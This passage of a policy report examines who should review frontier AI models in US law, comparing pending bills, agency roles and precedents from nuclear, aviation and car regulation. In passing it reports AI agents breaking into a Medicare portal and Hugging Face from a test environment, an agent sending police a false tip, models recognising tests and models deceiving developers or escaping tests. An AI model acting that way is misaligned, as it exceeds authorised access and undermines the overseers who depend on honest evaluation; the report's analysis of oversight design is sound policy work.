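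Koepke's point is well supported. Executive Order 14409 doesn't specify what any agency should do about a dangerous result, and the administration hasn't said how it will monitor the companies' promises under the September accord. Toh's claim that this weakens independent checks is plausible but harder to show. The best evidence would be a case in which government testers found a serious danger, nobody acted, and the danger caused harm. No such case seems to be public, but CAISI has published very few of its tests of American models, so outsiders would struggle to find one if it existed.

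### Overlapping reviewers

The Congressional Research Service lists five agencies and officials for the classified cyber benchmark and six for the voluntary framework, with seven in total across the two lists. It says the order leaves their proper roles in the technical work unclear. Fortune (2026) counts the disappearance of the testing agreements from the Commerce Department's website among the administration's "jumbled signals" that spring.

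Overlapping authority caused trouble in the dispute over Claude Fable 5, when the government reportedly approved the model before launch and forced it offline three days later. Critics could reasonably infer that a developer can't rely on one agency's approval if another may overrule it. But this is one case, and the people who say the government approved the model are close to Anthropic.

The Medicare documents show a milder problem. Services Australia, the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency), the National Office of Cyber Security and the AI Safety Institute all had some interest in the breach. They don't seem to have disagreed about it, but the news took days to get from one to the next. A standard contact list might have prevented most of the delay without any new legal authority.

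### Findings kept from the public

Google did not disclose its breaches until a newspaper asked about them. CAISI has also largely stopped publishing its research. Toh argues that decisions about these systems have immense public consequences and that officials should explain them publicly. Without a duty to review test results, agencies have no duty to publish reasons for their decisions.

But assigning authority doesn't guarantee openness. The Australian government was clearly responsible for its own portal but waited two weeks after OpenAI's email before telling the public. On 18 September the security chief at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. Staff in the minister's office worried that the company might announce it first.

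Some delay was justified, because describing the flaw while the portal was still online could have invited more attacks. That reason was much weaker after the portal went offline on 15 September. California's incident reports are also confidential, even though a state office is legally required to review them. A government that wants the public to see results must require publication separately.

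### Decisions made in an emergency

The June order against Anthropic is the main evidence that governments improvise when nobody has the authority to review a model. A reviewer with a published standard would probably have handled the dispute more calmly, but it might also have needed emergency powers, since the suspected bypass came to light after the launch.

In the Medicare case, Services Australia owned the portal, so its executives could confirm the flaw, discuss the drawbacks of closing the site and shut it down on the same day. Dealing with OpenAI took longer. The intelligence agency contacted the company's Australian team on 16 September, and the next day it helped schedule a call with the security team in San Francisco for five days later. The published timeline doesn't show anyone using a legal power to make OpenAI hand over its logs or suspend the agent.

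A faster call might not have changed much in this case, because the intrusion had happened three months earlier. It would matter far more if an agent were still inside a hospital's network.

### Developers choosing their own reviewer

Irregular told its clients about the breaches, acknowledged that some of its test environments had accidentally had internet access, and tightened its checks. Its case doesn't show the problem that critics of private testing usually worry about, which is that a developer will hire a lenient firm.

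The case shows that four competing developers can depend on the same tester, Irregular, so one mistake there affects all of them. The mistake went unreported for about two months. Irregular then told its clients, and each decided what to tell the public and when. OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. According to Constantin, the models' instructions described the environment as simulated, but it was connected to the real internet. A government reviewer could have established who was responsible, but it would have needed access to both companies' records.

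### The case for leaving authority unassigned

The most serious objection to letting an agency block models is that the tests aren't good enough. A cyber test with ten attempts often can't show whether a model is above or below a limit, and models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. There is still no standard process for testing how safely agents behave in the real world. The Associated Press mentions an agent that sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved homicide, and it is hard to think of a standard benchmark that would have predicted this. Irregular couldn't keep its test environment separate from the internet. If an agency had to approve or reject models on such evidence, it would make many mistakes, and a law that named today's tests might keep them in use long after better ones existed.

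*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), written by Ziosi and a dozen co-authors for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an evidence dilemma in which acting too early can entrench bad policies, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks. The paper defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence first, by letting companies design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. Some contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the reports, so they know the subject well but aren't entirely disinterested.

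This is a strong argument against an automatic pass mark, but a much weaker one against requiring someone to read the results, because a weak test still needs an expert to explain what it can't show. Even the Carnegie paper calls for California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Governments already act on poor evidence when they are frightened enough, as the June order showed. An agency with a formal role could at least ask for more attempts, or for a short delay while it checks.

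Others argue that ordinary law is sufficient. A company can sue if a model breaks into its systems, consumer regulators can investigate false safety claims, and prosecutors can pursue deliberate attacks. Courts hear both sides and deal with harm that has happened, so nobody has to guess what a model might do. The threat of lawsuits and bad publicity also affects developers before any judgment. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. It is spending over $500,000 a day searching old records for more incidents, which in less than three weeks equals CAISI's reported annual budget of $10 million.

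That spending is probably the best evidence for this view, although it started after the Hugging Face attack had become public. Ordinary law also depends on the victim knowing what happened. Services Australia couldn't have sued over a breach it hadn't noticed, and a company that fears a lawsuit has a reason to stay silent. The three companies in the Gemini case apparently suffered no harm, so they would have little to claim. In October, Australia was still considering whether the Medicare breach had broken any law, and any court case would come long after the event.

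Supporters of voluntary arrangements say companies share more when they don't fear punishment. The Congressional Research Service expects developers that join the US scheme to collaborate more closely on security with defence and civilian agencies, and to face more probing questions about their models. UK AISI's access to models without some of their safeguards supports this view, as does OpenAI's offer, in an email to Services Australia, to brief the agency's security staff and provide evidence.

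But OpenAI waited 29 days to send it, and Google still hasn't said which authorities it told. Companies may also object less to compulsory reporting than this argument assumes. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support it in Australia and elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He was apologising to angry politicians at the time, so his statement may not predict how the company would respond to a detailed bill. A duty to report incidents is also much easier for a developer to accept than a regulator with the power to delay its products.

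One can also defend the overlap, because several reviewers should catch more problems than a single reviewer would. The Fable dispute gives this some support. According to the government, Amazon's researchers found a serious bypass in a model that officials had reportedly already tested.

As with a second assessor for the NSA's test, the benefit of having more reviewers depends on their making different mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each miss 30% of dangerous flaws. If their errors are unrelated, all three will miss only 2.7% of the flaws (0.3³). But if none of them can detect 20% of the flaws and each misses 12.5% of the rest, each still misses 30% overall, and all three will miss about 20% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³). Irregular's clients had a similar problem because hiring the same firm exposed them to the same error.

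A government can have several reviewers and still make one official responsible for deciding whether to stop a launch. Under the present US arrangements, no official has to make that decision. If CAISI, the NSA and a private auditor each found the jailbreak in Osprey, the invented model from earlier in this report, Northgate would receive three warnings and could still launch the model.

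## Proposals to assign reviewing authority in US law

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward at least eight proposals for federal control of frontier models, but Congress had passed none. Unfinished bills lapse at the end of each Congress, which for the current one is 3 January 2027, and their sponsors then have to reintroduce them. For example, a group of senators introduced a bill on 19 December 2024 that would have created an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department and banned companies from deploying risky models. It lapsed 15 days later, and AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists it as defunct.

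| Proposal | Agency in charge | Who examines the model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Commerce writes the rules, NSA reviews | NSA | Introduced 10 November, in House committees |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy | Energy | Introduced September 2025, in a Senate committee |
| Great American AI Act | Commerce | Licensed private verifiers | Discussion draft from June |
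| FRONTIER Act | Commerce | Licensed private verifiers | Introduced 23 July, in House committees, revision under way |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce | Government evaluators inside developers | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce | Private verifiers | Introduced 3 December |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Nobody before release | Introduced 23 July, in a House committee |
| National AI Charter Act | A new charter authority | Federal testing facilities | Published outline, not introduced |

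The next Congress may be friendlier to these proposals. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). But most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate. President Trump has objected to anything that could hinder the industry, and Congress has not clearly agreed on what a law should contain, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (AP, 2026).

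### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would make the NSA's review compulsory. MeriTalk describes a process with five main steps:

1. The Commerce Department writes regulations for "covered foundation models", in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials.
2. Before a developer first releases a covered model, or deploys a substantially modified version, it gives the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.
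3. The NSA has 30 days to examine whether the model could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It can take another 30 days if it needs them.
4. The developer can generally deploy the model only if it implements the NSA's recommendations.
5. If the government doesn't finish the review in time, the developer can deploy the model anyway.

This proposal would fix several weaknesses of Executive Order 14409. Developers couldn't refuse the review, it would cover more than hacking, and one department would write the rules while another applied them. The rule on modified versions also matters because UK AISI found that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview could finish a cyber range that the earlier version it tested could not.

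If Northgate gave the NSA its hypothetical model Osprey six weeks before the planned launch, a review that used the extension would end 18 days after that date, and Northgate would still have to carry out the recommendations.

The duty to implement recommendations makes the NSA's advice close to an order. This works well when the NSA recommends blocking a particular jailbreak, but it might also recommend keeping Osprey from the public until every hospital has repaired its network, which could take years. The law should therefore limit what the NSA can recommend and require it to give reasons. Otherwise the agency could also ask for changes that suit its own analysts and have little to do with weapons.

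Letting developers release a model when the NSA misses its review deadline protects them from an agency that stalls, but it also makes safety depend on the NSA's staffing. If five developers each submitted six models or modified versions a year, the NSA would have 30 reviews to do. If each took 30 days, about 2.5 would be under way at any time (30 × 30/365), or about five if the NSA extended them all. If it had enough staff for only two reviews at a time, it would fall behind, and some models would be released without a finished review.

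New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* quotes Gottheimer saying the bill isn't about "stopping AI or stifling innovation". The bill doesn't include loss of control among its listed risks, and a review that starts before release wouldn't cover a model that a company uses only internally, such as the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal.

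### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Energy Department evaluate AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, if asked, hand over material such as code and model weights. A company that refused couldn't deploy its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

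The department already has some of the world's fastest computers and experts on nuclear weapons, so it could do tests that CAISI can't. But the fine and the ban apply only to companies that refuse to cooperate, so a company that cooperated fully could still release its model even if the model did very badly in the tests.

The senators seem to have intended this. They want tests to provide evidence for later rules, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, and the bill requires the department to propose a permanent system to Congress. Testing before writing rules was sensible in September 2025, when officials knew less about these models, but it looks slow now that the government has forced two models offline.

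### The Great American AI Act and state law

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would write CAISI into law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is about seven to ten times CAISI's reported budget, although Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. CAISI would evaluate models, but its standards would stay voluntary. Large developers would have to report serious incidents, and licensed private organisations would check their safety practices.

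The draft's most disputed provision would have barred states from regulating the development of frontier models for three years. States could still have applied general laws and regulated models after deployment. Trahan had already faced significant criticism over the idea, according to ArcaMax. Representative Erin Houchin, who supported the draft, argued that fifty different sets of rules would make it harder for American companies to compete with China.

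The draft Great American AI Act would have blocked state rules without giving a federal agency clear authority to stop a dangerous model, so officials might have known less than they do under California's law. However, a single set of rules would be simpler for developers, and few state offices could judge a cyber evaluation. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

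Outside groups disagree about the private verifiers. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a safety group, argues that doing without them would be riskier than relying on them. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen responds that without federal staff to enforce it, the law would be "just words on paper". Both could be right, since a government with too few testers may need private ones but also needs staff who can judge their work.

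### The FRONTIER Act's text

In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. This official would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and rules for licensing the verifiers.

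The main duties depend on a company's size over the previous three years. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it does. For a "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, a licensed verifier would also assess whether its precautions are good enough.

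"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose Osprey would bring $100 million in benefits, and a major attack on hospitals would cost $5 billion. If the chance of such an attack is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $5 million and Osprey passes. If the chance is 1 in 20, the expected harm is $250 million and it fails. A verifier could honestly defend either answer, because Northgate's 40 attempts on a replica network aren't enough to tell which figure is closer. The chance also depends on how many criminals try and how fast hospitals fix their systems.

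Applicants for a verifier's licence would propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate. A verifier would lose its licence if models it approved turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended a suitable fix. This rule is a good safeguard against lenient auditing, but it could make verifiers too cautious, because their safest course would be to recommend many fixes, whether or not they were worthwhile.

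The bill's definitions fit Osprey better than California's do. Help with a cyber weapon can count as a catastrophic risk even when a person guides the model, if the help isn't publicly available and the possible harm is large enough. Loss of control is a reportable incident even if nobody gets hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

But the Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. As training methods improve, developers will be able to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, and the Under Secretary couldn't lower the threshold to cover them. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the bill, also criticises the sponsors for dropping the earlier draft's whistleblower protections. The post calls the omission odd because the bill sets up a confidential channel for reporting incidents.

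As introduced, the bill would also have overridden California, New York and Illinois laws on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte hasn't formally joined the new version. Trahan may therefore have won over Democrats but lost the bill's main Republican sponsor, whose support matters while Trump can veto the bill.

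### SAFE, MONITOR and the kill switch

Trahan's revised bill, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would all let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each release and rely on private verifiers for testing. The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies, who would test models before internal use and again before release. The models would have to meet government standards.

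Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three. Under it, CAISI could limit how quickly a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development. This could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended harm their models caused to outsiders, which would have given the victims of the 2026 breaches a much easier case. The sponsors promise "due process" and would let states pass stricter laws, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office.

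Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after Congress passed it, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Some delay is hard to avoid because hiring and training embedded evaluators will take time. Congress could shorten the delay by funding CAISI to hire evaluators before the law passes.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down and would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order them to do so after a serious incident. It does not provide for any review of test results. Broadband Breakfast reports a maximum fine of $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Lieu wants to pass the bill before this Congress ends.

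Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack, but it probably wouldn't have covered that attack. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. The attack began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's outline goes furthest, as it would require AI companies to hold a federal charter, as national banks do, and high-risk systems to be approved before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out that the outline doesn't define "AI company". The outline would also restrict what else these companies could own and require them to recognise unions, so it would probably attract opponents who don't object to safety reviews.

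### What the companies and their critics want

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a June essay quoted by Rozenshtein that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" when outside assessors find unacceptable risks. He also asked for protection against political favouritism. Days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's best models offline without a published standard or a hearing. The company therefore has a strong interest in a law with clear grounds and deadlines. It also presents itself as the careful developer, so strict rules would probably burden it less than some of its competitors.

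OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in early June, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. OpenAI has also called for a stronger CAISI and told Australia's parliament that it would support mandatory incident reporting. A federal system would save OpenAI from following different rules in each state, and CAISI is a tester it already knows. The proposals may still be sincere, but AP notes that it is unclear how much oversight the companies would accept.

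Compulsory review could also protect both companies from competition. If a review cost $10 million, that would be 0.05% of yearly revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 10% for one earning $100 million. FRONTIER's size thresholds partly address this, though they would exempt a small company even if it built a dangerous model.

Opponents of licensing worry that slow or incompetent officials will delay useful products, and that a government could use licences to punish companies it dislikes. Trump sees the industry as vital to global competition and the stock market, and favours "self-policing". The worry about favouritism is reasonable after the government's treatment of Anthropic, but it applies at least as strongly to the present system. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Without a statute, the White House keeps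 its influence over releases and doesn't have to explain its decisions, so it has a reason to prefer the current arrangement.

Other critics think a licence from a reviewing agency is too weak, because they object to building the models at all. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, and a new group called Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier development.

### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

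Congress has dealt before with an agency that both promoted a technology and judged its safety. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission both encouraged and regulated civilian nuclear power. By the early 1970s critics, including some government scientists, accused it of playing down doubts about reactors' emergency cooling systems. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and weapons to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

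The AI bills would mostly recreate the arrangement that Congress ended, in which the reviewing agency also had a stake in the technology. The Commerce Department helps American companies sell abroad, the NSA wants to use frontier models, and the Energy Department works with AI companies on scientific research. An independent commission, whose members the president couldn't easily remove, would have fewer conflicts of interest, but its independence might face a challenge in court.

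A separate safety agency can still favor the industry it regulates. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. An agency responsible only for safety may also pay too little attention to the benefits of what it regulates. The NRC approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, although high costs and weak demand were major reasons. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to take more account of the benefits of nuclear power.

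The comparison fails mainly because of differences in staffing and time. The government had developed nuclear technology itself, so in 1974 it already had a large regulatory staff to move into the new agency. Most people who can test frontier models work for developers, and dividing CAISI's small staff would create two weak offices. A long licensing process is also tolerable for reactors because they take years to build, whereas an AI model could be out of date before a similar process finished.

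### Delegated checks and the Boeing 737 MAX

Airlines can't fly a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies its design, but the FAA lets manufacturers' employees do many of the checks on its behalf. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could automatically push the nose down, even in response to a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, and key FAA officials didn't learn of the change. Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

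FRONTIER and MONITOR would also delegate checks, but to outside firms, which is better than using the developer's own staff. The crashes suggest that developers should also have to report any important change made after the assessment, which the American AI Security Act and FRONTIER partly address with their rules on modifications. They also suggest that the agency needs enough experts of its own to notice when a verifier has misunderstood something. Congress took similar steps for aircraft in 2020, when it required manufacturers to disclose more safety information and gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf.

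Delegating review is harder for AI than for aircraft. The FAA had detailed design rules for Boeing's employees to apply, while FRONTIER would let verifiers propose their own methods because no agreed ones exist. The FAA also grounded every 737 MAX in the United States for 20 months, but nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. Aircraft rules mostly guard against accidents, whereas in many AI tests the testers have to anticipate people who are trying to cause harm.

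### Car safety and recalls

Carmakers certify that a new model meets federal safety standards and can then sell it without the government's approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration later buys some cars, tests them and can order a recall if it finds a dangerous defect. A similar law for AI would let Northgate release Osprey without waiting for approval, but Northgate would be responsible for a false certificate and the government could withdraw Osprey.

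Recalls suit models that run on a developer's servers fairly well. Anthropic shut off Fable worldwide within hours, whereas car recalls depend on owners, who often ignore the notices for years. Northgate could also restore an earlier version while it fixed Osprey.

The comparison with cars doesn't hold for open weights, which no agency can recall. Car defects also tend to show up over many separate crashes, which gives a regulator time to notice a pattern, but a model could help attackers damage hundreds of hospitals in its first week. Carmakers also have published standards to test against. A car body can't recognise a crash test, but software can be written to recognise when it is being tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them, and outside researchers helped expose this by measuring exhaust on the road. AI reviewers probably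 need similar checks on how a released model behaves in ordinary use.

Congress could combine the two approaches. It could require approval before a company publishes the weights of a model above a certain capability, and allow certification, with the power to recall, for models that stay on servers. The longest delays would then apply to open-weight models, where mistakes are hardest to undo, though their developers would reasonably complain that the rule favours closed competitors.

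### The choices a statute must make

Congress has to choose an agency that can understand the tests and make an unwelcome decision. CAISI has relevant experience but little money, the NSA has staff and classified information but wants to use the models, and the Energy Department is strongest on nuclear risks. All three could contribute tests if the law makes one official responsible for the decision. That official would need protection from being fired over a particular finding. Neither CAISI's director nor FRONTIER's Under Secretary clearly has that protection.

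The risks a law covers determine which experts the reviewing agency needs. A short list, such as cyberattacks and weapons, is easier to test for and to defend in court, but it would not cover a model that deceives its developer or escapes from a test, as several did in 2026. Congress also has to decide whether to cover models that companies use only internally, because a review tied to release starts too late for them.

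Congress could define the harm that a model must not make substantially easier, and have the agency publish detailed tests and revise them every year. This would probably be better than putting a number in the law, such as a 20% limit on successful break-ins, because Congress would be slow to change the number after testers found a better method. FRONTIER's comparison of benefits and risks is more flexible, but two reviewers could easily disagree about both the benefits and the risks.

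American merger law is a useful precedent for the deadline. Companies planning a large merger usually wait 30 days while the government reviews it. If officials ask for more information, the wait continues until the companies have supplied it and officials have had time to read it. The review period for AI should likewise start only when the developer has handed over a complete file and a working model. Otherwise Northgate could submit half the logs and wait for the NSA to run out of time.

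If the reviewer misses the deadline, the American AI Security Act favours release. The opposite rule would let officials who may be under political pressure block a model by doing nothing, which is a serious power. But releasing weights can't be undone. A fair compromise would let a closed model go ahead after a missed deadline, since the government could still withdraw it, but make an open-weight developer wait for a ruling from a court or senior official.

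Appeals need to be fast, because winning a case after a year is of little use to a developer. Companies can normally challenge a federal agency's decision in court, so Congress mainly has to avoid exempting the reviewer from such challenges, as it did for export controls. Judges could look at classified test results in private. Fast appeals may also help the law survive a constitutional challenge. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to act quickly and to go to court itself to stop a film from being shown. Courts have not settled how far this protection applies to AI models, but a licensing law without prompt court review would be easier to challenge.

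Finally, the law has to specify what the agency publishes. The agency could withhold working exploits and classified questions but publish its decision, its main reasons and the conditions it imposed. It should also report how many reviews it started, how long they took and how many it failed to finish. Without those figures, Congress couldn't tell whether the NSA was letting models through because they had passed or because it had run out of time.
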